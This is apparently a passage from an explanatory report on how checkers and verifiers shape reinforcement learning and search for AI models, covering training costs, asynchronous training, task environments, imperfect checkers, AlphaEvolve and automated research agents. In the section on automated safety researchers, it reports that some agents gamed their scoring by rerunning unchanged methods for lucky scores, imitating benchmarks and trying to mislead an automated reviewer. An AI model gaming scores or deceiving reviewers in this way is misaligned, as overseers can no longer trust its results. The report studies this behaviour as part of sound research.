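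The attempts cost money too. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Mechanize, which sells training environments, assumes that one attempt at a long task will soon use 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, or $7.50. At that length, the 8,000 attempts in the example would cost $60,000, compared with $1,200 at 10,000 tokens each.

Human review would therefore multiply the cost of an update by more than 50 when attempts are short, but only roughly double it when they are long. This comparison understates the cost of reviewing long attempts, because they usually take longer to judge. A GDPval review cost $86, so 8,000 reviews at that price would cost $688,000.

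### How little one verdict tells

A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only if both results are equally likely. If p is the model's success rate, the average information in a verdict is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a success rate of 1%, this is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits. Most of the verdicts are failures, which the developer could have predicted. GRPO also needs groups that contain both outcomes. Among groups of eight, their share is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸:

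| Success rate | Bits per verdict | Groups of eight with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 7.7% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 57% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 99.2% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 7.7% |

At a success rate of 1%, the model would learn from only 77 of the 1,000 problems in the example. With human reviewers, each useful group would cost about $860, compared with $67 at a success rate of 50%.

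Long tasks easily produce such low success rates. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the task only 1.2% of the time. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the task 12% of the time. Developers therefore often train a model on examples of similar work first, so that it succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

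Larger groups also help. With 64 attempts per problem instead of eight, 47% of groups contain both a success and a failure at a success rate of 1%, though each group costs eight times as much to run. For a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use training environments. Several wanted a success rate of at least 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A single success also shows that the task is possible. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

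A model that already succeeds 99% of the time (the last row of the table) gets as little information per verdict as one that succeeds 1% of the time, so removing its remaining mistakes can take a great many attempts.

### Does reinforcement learning waste computing?

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argues that this shortage of information limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. His essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), compares reinforcement learning with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Each token can give the model up to 16 bits of information early in pre-training and about 3 bits near the end. In reinforcement learning, a model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets a verdict that carries at most one bit. Ord guesses that the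 hardest tasks take more than a million tokens.

He concludes that the switch to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. He cautions that these figures are upper limits, that a model may not absorb all the available information, and that some information is more valuable than other information. For example, knowing whether a program works is more useful for programming than knowing the exact words of a stranger's online comment.

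DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose about fivefold during training, even though the verdicts used to train it contained at most 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that describes itself as speculative, suggests that reinforcement learning works because a reward concerns only success at the task, whereas most of the information in pre-training goes toward predicting words that have little to do with any particular task. The essay points out that models learn less from imitating their own successful attempts than from reinforcement learning, although imitation gives a signal for every token and should work much better if only the number of bits mattered.

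This explains why a small signal can quickly improve a skill the model partly has. It is consistent with Ord's view that reinforcement learning will produce great depth in the tasks it covers and little improvement elsewhere. The essay also predicts narrow gains, and acknowledges that reinforcement learning could not teach a model language from scratch.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that developers need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much computing on each answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on reinforcement learning are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. The estimate also doesn't confirm the information argument. If every verdict taught a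 fixed fraction of what a page of text teaches, reinforcement learning would need a lot of computing from the start, but its returns would not necessarily diminish faster.

### Getting more from each attempt

Partial credit, such as the share of tests that a program passes, can carry more than one bit. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from even a very fine scale. Process reward models also give more feedback per attempt, but they have the drawbacks described earlier.

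Self-distillation gives a signal for every token without a checker. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes it in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026). Suppose a model spends a long session on a company's software and learns that one test always fails on Mondays. The model acts as the teacher when it has the session's notes in its context. The same model without the notes acts as the student and attempts the task. Training then moves the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's, so the lesson ends up in the weights.

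If the student makes an early mistake, everything it writes afterwards follows from that mistake. The teacher's probabilities are then a poor guide, because the teacher would never have been in that position. Patel mentions a remedy in which the teacher rewrites the attempt from the mistake onwards. A harder problem is that the teacher may have drawn the wrong lesson from the session, and without an outside check, training would pass that lesson on to the student.

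### Waiting for the slowest attempt

In synchronous training, the simplest kind, every processor waits until all the attempts in a batch have finished and been judged. Then the model updates and the next batch starts. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating attempts takes 50 to 80% of each training step. The longest 1% of attempts are more than ten times the median length, so most of the hardware waits for a few attempts to finish.

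Tasks with tools add delays. In *RollArt*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) timed training steps on SWE-bench tasks, using 32 GPUs and 128 attempts per step. A normal step took 366 seconds. Generating text took 54% of that time, updating the weights 23%, and starting the environments 15%. When environments timed out, the average step took 513 seconds. In production this happened about once in ten steps, which would add only about 4% to the total time, so ordinary waiting takes more time than these failures.

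Even a fast checker can waste hardware. In the same study, a model judge used 7.4% of the capacity of its four dedicated GPUs, because attempts tend to finish in bursts. In another test, moving the judge to a shared pool that grows and shrinks with demand raised GPU utilization from 6% to 88%.

Asynchronous training removes much of the waiting, because some processors generate attempts continuously while others update the model with the finished ones. Delays can still reduce throughput. *Sandman* (2026), which draws on 122 production training runs, points out that an attempt waiting for its sandbox, an isolated copy of the task's software, still occupies one of a limited number of places. A system with 1,000 places and ten-minute attempts completes 100 attempts a minute. If each attempt also waits two minutes for a sandbox, the system completes about 83 a minute.

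### Learning from an outdated model

Another drawback of asynchronous training is that the model may change several times between writing an attempt and being trained on it. The verdict on the attempt is still correct, but the attempt may contain mistakes the current model no longer makes, or lack behaviors it has since learned.

Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL*, measured the effect on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They limited how many updates old an attempt could be and compared ordinary PPO with a corrected version. Ordinary PPO limits how far the new model can move from the one that wrote the attempt. If that model is old, the limit holds training back near an outdated version. The corrected method measures the limit from a recent version instead, and adjusts separately for the age of the attempt. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was:

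| Maximum age of an attempt, in updates | Ordinary PPO | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 42.0% | Not needed |
| 1 | 41.8% | 42.1% |
| 4 | 23.3% | 42.2% |
| 8 | 35.7% | 41.0% |
| 16 | 35.8% | 38.7% |
| No limit | 34.0% | 36.9% |

Without the correction, a limit of four updates did much more harm than a limit of eight, which suggests that single runs vary a lot. The overall pattern is still clear, because the corrected version lost at most one point at limits up to eight and more than one point at higher limits.

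*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) separates the age an attempt gains while the model writes it from the age it gains afterwards, measured in model updates. Suppose version 10 of a model writes the first half of an attempt, version 11 writes the second half, and training uses the attempt at version 15. The attempt's average age is then 4.5 updates, of which 0.5 come from writing and 4 from waiting, and a slow checker adds to the waiting.

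The PACE method discards surplus attempts when too many are waiting. If the target is 600 and 1,000 are waiting, it aims to discard 40%. Discarding by age alone would remove many long attempts at hard problems, so PACE is less likely to discard an attempt if the current model is about as likely to write its opening as the earlier version that wrote it.

Hu and colleagues avoid mixing versions within an attempt. Their system keeps several versions of the model running, and each attempt finishes with the version that started it. All four teams report large gains over synchronous training:

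| System | Gain | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AReaL (Fu and colleagues) | 1.6 to 2.8 times as fast | Mathematics and code |
| RollArt (Gao and colleagues) | 2.05 times as fast | A mixture of tasks with tools |
| DORA (Hu and colleagues) | 2.12 times the throughput | Mathematics |
| PACE (Li and colleagues) | Equal results with 47.1% less GPU time | Mathematics |

AReaL's largest gain was a reduction in training time from 41.0 hours with the team's own synchronous version to 14.8 hours. Another synchronous system would have needed an estimated 33.6 hours, which would make AReaL 2.3 times as fast.

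On 4,096 processors, DORA generated attempts up to 6.2 times as fast as a synchronous system. This figure excludes the rest of the training step. If generation takes 50 to 80% of a step and the other stages stay the same, the whole step runs 1.7 to 3.0 times as fast.

### How late can a verdict be?

These results give a checker a rough deadline of eight updates, or about 49 minutes at 366 seconds per update. Both the attempt and its verdict have to fit into that time. A two-minute test run fits easily. A human review that takes a day would arrive about 236 updates after the attempt, and an outcome that takes six months would arrive about 43,000 updates after it.

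A developer can instead update the model less often, as Anthropic did when it retrained about once a week on new human comparisons. The developer can also use a reward model to predict the slow verdict immediately, though the predictions have the errors described earlier.

Late results can bias training as well as slow it down. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that short attempts finish first, so an asynchronous system that trains on attempts as they arrive starts with mostly short ones. The model may then learn a false connection between length and reward. To prevent this, the Solar Open 2 team generates several batches of attempts before the first update so that long ones have time to finish.

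Time limits can create false negatives. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes a project that trained a model to paint watercolours by writing code. When the program that drew or scored a picture timed out, the system recorded a reward of zero, as if the picture were bad. The developer fixed this by excluding those attempts from the group.

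### Why tasks must restart

GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, so each attempt has to start from the same state. If eight agents try to book a flight on a live website with one seat left, the first to finish gets the seat and the other seven fail, even if all eight took the same actions. GRPO would give the winner an advantage of +2.65 and reinforce everything it did, although it succeeded only because it finished first.

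A software task avoids this problem because every agent gets its own copy of the project. In OpenEnv, a common interface for environments, `reset` starts a new attempt and `step` carries out an action and returns the result. Providing enough copies takes a lot of engineering. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an installation of about 160 machines that serves about 3 million sandboxes a day, with a peak of around 380,000 at once. At one sandbox per attempt, that is enough each day for about 375 updates of 8,000 attempts, the size used in the example. The system also saves the state of unfinished attempts, so they can continue after an interruption.

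Patel argues that this ability to repeat a task, which he calls "grindability", matters as much as the ability to check it. His main example is computer use, in which a model operates websites and ordinary programs. He sees much slower progress there than in coding, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. A developer can run a thousand agents on copies of a software project, but Amazon would detect and block that many agents practising on its checkout page. Barber and Denain report that Amazon has blocked most AI agents and sued Perplexity over its shopping tool.

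Repeatability can't be the whole explanation, and Patel also mentions the shortage of good visual training data. Results from related office and service tasks partly support him. Hu and colleagues trained a model on tasks that included simulated customer service. Its score on Tau2-bench, which tests such work, rose from 47.6 to 99.3 for telecom customers, but only from 72.75 to 76.5 for airline customers. A developer can restart both simulations, so something else must explain the difference. The training included tasks from Tau2-bench, so these scores don't show how the model would do with real customers.

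In Calendar Gym, an environment for scheduling meetings, agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the task named the exact calendars and about 40% when it described them in ordinary language. A repeatable environment lets a model practise the harder version but doesn't make that version easy.

Patel expects computer use to improve greatly once AI systems can build their own accurate copies of websites. He is less optimistic about AI winning court cases, elections or customers for a new business. These take months or years, and nobody can rerun an election a thousand times with one speech changed. An AI could practise in a simulation, as EfficientZero did with Atari games by playing dozens of imagined games for each step in the real one, but an election is much harder to simulate accurately than a video game.

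Live feedback can work without restarts if there is enough of it. The code editor Cursor has a model that suggests edits and learns from which ones programmers accept. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so differences between individual situations can average out. Few court cases or companies could supply nearly that many.

### What environments cost

The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that a copy of a website for agents to practise on costs about $20,000, and that OpenAI bought hundreds of these copies to develop ChatGPT Agent. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the cost of a high-quality copy of a complex product, such as the messaging program Slack, at around $300,000. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, so a $300,000 copy used for 300 tasks would cost $1,000 per task.

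A single task, including its instructions and grader, usually costs between $200 and $2,000, and rarely as much as $20,000. The 1,000 problems in the example would therefore cost between $200,000 and $2 million. Exclusive rights cost four or five times as much as a licence that lets the seller supply other laboratories.

Mechanize compares these prices with the cost of computing for each task. At $7.50 per attempt and 64 attempts per task, one training run costs $480 per task, and five runs cost $2,400. A developer who saves a few hundred dollars on a badly made task may therefore waste much more on computing. The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. With 16 attempts per task, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, the five-run total falls to $600. Mechanize also benefits if laboratories buy expensive tasks.

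The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with OpenAI's projected $19 billion for research computing in 2026. Money may not be the main constraint, since the people they interviewed said the hardest part was producing more tasks without lowering quality. One complained that many copied websites are too buggy to be useful.

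### How many environments exist?

Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* (July 2026) brings together about 365,000 open tasks from 23 collections. About 198,000 are software engineering tasks, 137,600 are search tasks and 28,600 involve typing commands into a computer. At $200 to $2,000 each, that many tasks would cost $73 million to $730 million. However, automated methods produced many of them, and not all of them work.

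For several of the software collections, Prime Intellect checked that the tests failed before any change and passed with the reference solution. It retried failures up to ten times to find tests that fail only occasionally. The share of tasks that passed varied enormously:

| Collection | Tasks before checking | Tasks kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
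| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench-V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |

The total of 365,000 includes all 32,079 tasks from SWE-rebench-V2, so the number of usable tasks is smaller. It also includes a few thousand tasks from benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, which developers normally keep out of training so the scores remain meaningful. The validation can't detect overly strict tests, because the reference solution always passes its own tests.

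Many of the search tasks are also hard to repeat exactly. Most let the developer choose the search tool, and if that tool searches the live web, two attempts at the same question may find different pages. BrowseComp-Plus avoids this with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, but it has only 830 questions.

The release covers only three kinds of work. Companies that build environments are now moving into office tasks such as expense reports, spreadsheets and customer records, where they can copy the software and check the result. For work that no environment covers, developers have to hope that skills carry over from other tasks, and Patel considers it an open question how far they do. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but that training on them carries over less well to other abilities, which may be one reason buyers want more varied work.

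## Searching for solutions with a checker

A developer with one hard problem, rather than thousands of practice tasks, can search for a solution without changing the model's weights. A search can keep improving for a long time if the checker never accepts a wrong answer, but extra attempts may soon stop helping if it sometimes does.

### Drawing attempts until one passes

The simplest kind of search is repeated sampling, in which the model keeps trying until an attempt passes. If each attempt has a probability p of being right and the checker is perfect, the chance of success within N attempts is

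1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of being correct, a search with a perfect checker has a 63% chance of finding a correct solution within 100 attempts and a 99% chance within 459. Lean's kernel, which checks formal proofs, is close to a perfect checker, apart from its rare bugs.

Now suppose the checker rejects 10% of correct attempts and accepts 2% of wrong ones. Of 10,000 attempts, 100 are correct, and the checker accepts 90 of them. It also accepts 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only 90 of the 288 accepted attempts, or 31%, are correct. On a harder problem, where 0.1% of attempts are correct, the checker accepts 9 correct attempts and about 200 wrong ones, so only 4% of accepted attempts are correct.

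Generating more attempts doesn't change these percentages. With 100,000 attempts at the first problem, the checker would accept 900 correct answers and 1,980 incorrect ones, and the developer still couldn't tell them apart.

The length of a search is a poor guide to whether the accepted attempt is correct. The first acceptance comes after about 35 attempts on the first problem and 48 on the second. The second problem is ten times as hard, but the wait is only 1.4 times as long because nearly all the attempts accepted on it are wrong.

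Youden's index (J), which was useful for predicting how fast a model learns, is a poor guide here. The table shows five checkers on the problem with 1% of attempts correct:

| False negative rate | False positive rate | J | Accepted attempts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0.88 | 31% |
| 0% | 2% | 0.98 | 34% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.89 | 48% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.90 | 90% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.50 | 83% |

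Removing every false negative hardly helps, while halving the false positives helps a lot. The last checker has by far the lowest J but is the second best for this search. It rejects half of the correct solutions, but the model can make more attempts.

### When more attempts make things worse

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this ceiling on short Python problems. It used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the checker and the much larger extended test suites as the ground truth. For HumanEval, each model generated at least 200 programs per problem.

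Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. This limits how far sampling can make up for a weaker model. If a strong model's first try is right 90% of the time and a weak model's passing programs are right 85% of the time, the weak model can't catch up by writing more programs. Stroebl and colleagues found several models that couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many programs they wrote. Most of the effect came from the problems with the poorest tests.

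They also penalized wrong programs. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed lost between 0 and 8 points, and finding nothing earned 0. Even with free computing, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For some weak models it was zero, so it was better not to use them at all.

A limit on attempts helps because it leaves the hardest problems unanswered. Suppose a model faces 1,000 easy problems, where half of its attempts are right, and 1,000 hard ones, where 1% are right. The checker again has 10% false negatives and 2% false positives, and each wrong program costs 2 points:

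| Attempts allowed per problem | Right answers | Wrong answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 459 | 30 | 399 |
| 5 | 976 | 114 | 748 |
| 10 | 1,055 | 196 | 663 |
| No limit | 1,291 | 709 | −127 |

The model solves nearly all the easy problems within five attempts. After that, most of the newly accepted programs are for hard problems, and more than two thirds of those are wrong. Unlimited sampling would be best if wrong answers did no harm, so a developer needs to know how harmful they are before choosing a limit on attempts.

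The models in this study are old, and current models would solve most of these problems on the first try. But the argument still applies to any problem that a model rarely solves and whose checker sometimes accepts wrong answers.

### Can a stricter threshold remove the ceiling?

Many checkers give a score instead of a yes or no, so a developer can raise the score needed to pass. This rejects more wrong answers but also more right ones. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out the limits of this approach for a single question in *ROC-n-reroll*. They compared rejection sampling, which stops at the first answer above a threshold, with best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers.

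Let T be the share of right answers that pass and F the share of wrong ones. As the threshold rises, both usually fall towards zero, and what matters is the ratio between them. If T/F approaches r at the strictest thresholds, and p is again the share of attempts that are right, then the highest accuracy that either method can reach is

rp / (rp + 1 − p)

In the example above, p = 1% and r = 0.90/0.02 = 45, so the ceiling is 31%. To raise it to 90%, r would have to be about 900. The ceiling disappears only if some right answers score higher than every wrong one.

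If higher-scoring answers are always more likely to be right, rejection sampling needs less computing than best-of-n for the same accuracy, and best-of-n never gets worse as n grows. A decline like the one in the reward-model experiments described earlier can therefore happen only if the checker gives some of its highest scores to answers that are less likely to be right than lower-scoring ones.

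A trial with few attempts per problem can't show where accuracy will level off. With few attempts, success depends on whether the checker can reject obviously bad answers, but with many, it depends on whether the checker can tell a right answer from the most convincing wrong ones. Dorner and colleagues had a small Qwen3 model answer school mathematics problems and used two larger ones as checkers. The two checkers gave the same accuracy with few attempts per problem, but their results diverged as the number of attempts grew. A separate theory in *Test-Time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee et al., 2026) also includes a regime in which performance levels off.

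A better checker can raise the limit on what search achieves. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that model judges choose better among long attempts by agents when they use a finer scale, repeat their evaluations and score separate criteria. Repetition helps only with errors that vary between evaluations, so rerunning a test suite that missed a bug will normally not catch it.

### How AlphaEvolve improves a program

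Repeated sampling starts again with each attempt. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve builds on its earlier attempts, as Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. The first program can be very crude.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database, along with some others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
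3. A language model proposes edits, each consisting of a piece of existing code and its replacement. The original version used two Gemini models, a fast one for many ideas and a stronger one for occasional better ones.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the evaluation function on the new program.
5. It stores the program and its scores in the database, then returns to step 2. The database keeps a variety of programs, because a weaker one may contain an idea that later proves useful.

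For the hexagon-packing problem from the first section, the evaluation function could run the program to get each small hexagon's position, check that none overlap, and return the negative of the outer hexagon's size, so that smaller outer hexagons score higher. AlphaEvolve reduced the outer hexagon's edge length in one such problem from 4.000 to 3.942.

For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for an answer rather than produce it directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best answer so far. Early programs made large gains from a poor start, and later ones specialised in fine adjustments.

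Testing in stages saves computing time. A new program first runs on small or easy cases, and only promising ones go on to harder tests. If 1,000 programs each take a one-minute test and the 100 that pass take a ten-hour full test, the total is about 1,017 hours, compared with 10,000 if every program took the full test. But staged testing would discard a program that does badly on small cases and well on large ones.

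### Results and the cost of evaluation

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, from 1969, needed 49.

The matrix search could easily have produced false positives, since a method that is only approximately right may look exact when a computer rounds its results. The evaluation function therefore rounded every number in a method to the nearest whole or half number before checking the method. With an exact check like this, the ceiling on repeated sampling doesn't apply, and searching longer can't make the result worse.

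Google's engineers had to rely on measurements and simulations to check AlphaEvolve's solutions. AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres, using a simulator based on past workloads. The engineers tested the rule on more recent workloads before adopting it, and it now recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, which would otherwise sit idle. Another search made an operation used in training Gemini 23% faster on average, which cut total training time by 1%. A third sped up part of a language model by 32%. That search tested each candidate on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

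When a model makes better proposals, a search needs fewer of them and can spend more computing time checking each one. FunSearch, DeepMind's 2023 forerunner to AlphaEvolve, evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a language model, so each evaluation could take at most about 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples, so it can spend around 100 computing hours on each one. The total computing time is similar, since a million 20-minute evaluations take about 333,000 hours and 3,000 evaluations of 100 hours take 300,000.

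Delay still matters because each round builds on the last. The 48-multiplication method came from a search program that had gone through 15 rounds of changes. If each round took 100 hours on one machine, all 15 would take about two months, or 15 hours if the work were spread over 100 machines.

Evolution also improved the results. In tests on two problems, a version that always gave the model the same initial program did clearly worse with the same amount of compute.

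Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve's need for an automated evaluator its main limitation. This requirement excludes tasks that need experiments by hand, including much of natural science. Writing the evaluator can also take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led to valid solutions. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* shows that customers still have to specify the evaluation metrics themselves.

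Several open-source systems now work in a similar way, and CodeEvolve is one of the strongest. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that the system equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. It also beat two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on 6 of 9 problems under the same conditions. The comparison with AlphaEvolve is less reliable because the two systems didn't run with matching budgets.

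### Searching for ways to make models safer

Research agents can use the same approach when their goal has a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 train small open models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score.

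Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the score was the share of possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new result − original result) / (perfect result − original result)

A model that went from 40% to 70% would score 0.5. The overall score was the geometric mean of the benchmark scores. Scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by ignoring one benchmark. Methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities were disqualified.

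The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas on seven of the failures from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. At about $4 an hour per agent, five agents running for 48 hours cost about $960 in model fees, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents' best method was the highest-scoring of roughly 150. The comparison is therefore better evidence that repeated feedback helps than that the agents have good judgment.

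Picking the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates quality. In training, random errors partly cancel out, but a search that keeps the best score favours scores that were raised by chance. If the errors are normally distributed, the best of ten scores for the same model is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too high.

Some agents exploited this. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score. In others, agents built training data that imitated the benchmarks or tried to mislead the automated reviewer. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None of the 39 attempts was among the methods that Chen and colleagues reported.

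In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 solutions, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% may be somewhat inflated because the search had optimised for the same audit.

Chen and colleagues expect more difficulty with failures that have no benchmark, because an agent then has nothing to optimise, and with failures that appear only after days of work. They worry that progress on safety could fall behind progress on abilities, where feedback is easier to get.

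### Choosing experiments on a fixed budget

The agents in that study could test a method in half an hour. When experiments take longer, choosing the right ones matters more. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data. A model or a human expert designed the experiments, and a separate coding agent carried them out. Each run had 40 hours on one H100 GPU, and experiments ran one at a time.

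The main measure is a multiplier showing how much less computing a model needs than the best expert to reach the expert's final score. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The baseline was fairly demanding because it was the best attempt on each task among 24 experts. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

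The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months. Models are therefore reaching an expert's score much sooner, but their progress beyond it is slower. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new idea.

These tasks have unusually good feedback, because scoring typically takes less than ten minutes and has little noise. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also withheld the score and how it was calculated. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both drops are large, but with so few tasks, neither was statistically significant. Without the score, the models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled what it expected in the hidden test, while Opus 4.5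 mostly used part of its own training data, which often predicted the real score poorly.

The best human experts handled noise better than Claude Fable 5.1 did. They first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude rarely repeated an experiment, which made it more likely to build on a lucky result.

Predicting results would save computing because researchers could skip experiments with obvious outcomes. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the previous score and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. *rTaste* (2026) had agents propose five inexpensive experiments, forecast which would succeed and rank them. The agents were worse at judging their own proposals.

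### When confirmation takes longer than the search

In biology, a search may take two days, and confirming its results may take much longer. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two Claude models designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. In one setup, they had 48 hours and up to 12,500 GPU-hours, or about 260 GPUs running continuously. The models used existing programs to create and screen designs, but only laboratory tests could establish whether a protein attached to its target.

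According to Enterprise DNA (2026), a summary of the research, laboratory tests confirmed 354 of 1,320 designs, with at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets. About 73% of the designs passed the computer screening but failed in the laboratory. That failure rate would be far too high for software released without further checks, but it is good for a search that tests every result in a laboratory, where one working protein per target may be enough.

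## Combining cheap checks with a few reliable ones

The protein designers in the last section screened their designs on computers before sending any to a laboratory. Developers training AI can similarly use a cheap check on most attempts and a reliable one on a few. The benefit depends heavily on which attempts they choose for the reliable check.

### Rechecking what a rule rejects

Rule-based checkers in mathematics err mostly by rejecting right answers, so a second check is most useful on rejections. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to review only the answers that the rule-based checker rejects. TinyV takes the problem, the answer key and the attempted answer, then outputs "True" or "False". A version that wrote out its reasoning first was too slow for training.

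Suppose that 400 of 1,000 attempts are right. The rule rejects 15% of the right answers and accepts no wrong ones. The small model then accepts 80% of the right answers it reviews and 5% of the wrong ones:

| | Rule alone | Rule, then small model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 340 of 400 | 388 of 400 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0 of 600 | 30 of 600 |
| False negative rate | 15% | 3% |
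| False positive rate | 0% | 5% |
| Youden's index (J) | 0.85 | 0.92 |

A right answer now fails only if both checkers reject it, which happens in 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% of cases. But the cascade doesn't recheck accepted answers, so its false positive rate can only equal or exceed the rule's. AlphaEvolve's staged tests have the opposite effect because they recheck the programs that pass. On a hard problem with 20 right attempts in 1,000, the rule alone would accept 17 answers, all of them right. The cascade would accept about 19 right answers and 49 wrong ones, which would be a bad trade in a search.

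TinyV raised the average accuracy of two Qwen models on four benchmarks by 2.6 and 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. Early in training, the rule rejected every attempt at about half of the problems, while larger judges rejected every attempt at only 35%. Rechecking therefore gave GRPO a signal on problems that would otherwise have provided none.

Almost all of the general-purpose model's gain came from 250 problems that the team had selected because their answers are hard to check. Its average on the other three benchmarks rose by only 0.2 points, compared with 1.6 for the model specialised in mathematics. The team also trained on problems where the rule had made mistakes, so the gain would probably be smaller on an ordinary training set. Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's own false positive rate is unreported. They describe a similar cascade that gained 2.3 points but took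 25.7% more training time.

A much more accurate checker may barely improve the trained model. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify, a language model trained to check answers, was far more accurate than the rule-based Math-Verify on a fixed set of answers, but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. A likely reason is that models adapt to a checker that is strict about format. In the same study, the model learned to put its answers in the box that Math-Verify requires, which would remove some of the Math-Verify errors that xVerify could have corrected.

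### Training on a majority vote

A developer without an answer key can use the model's most common answer instead. If eight attempts give the answers 7, 7, 9, 12, 15, 20, 31 and 44, and the right answer is 50, the method wrongly uses 7 as the key. Six of the eight rewards are still correct, because those six attempts are wrong and get no reward. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers tried this method, called TTRL, only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

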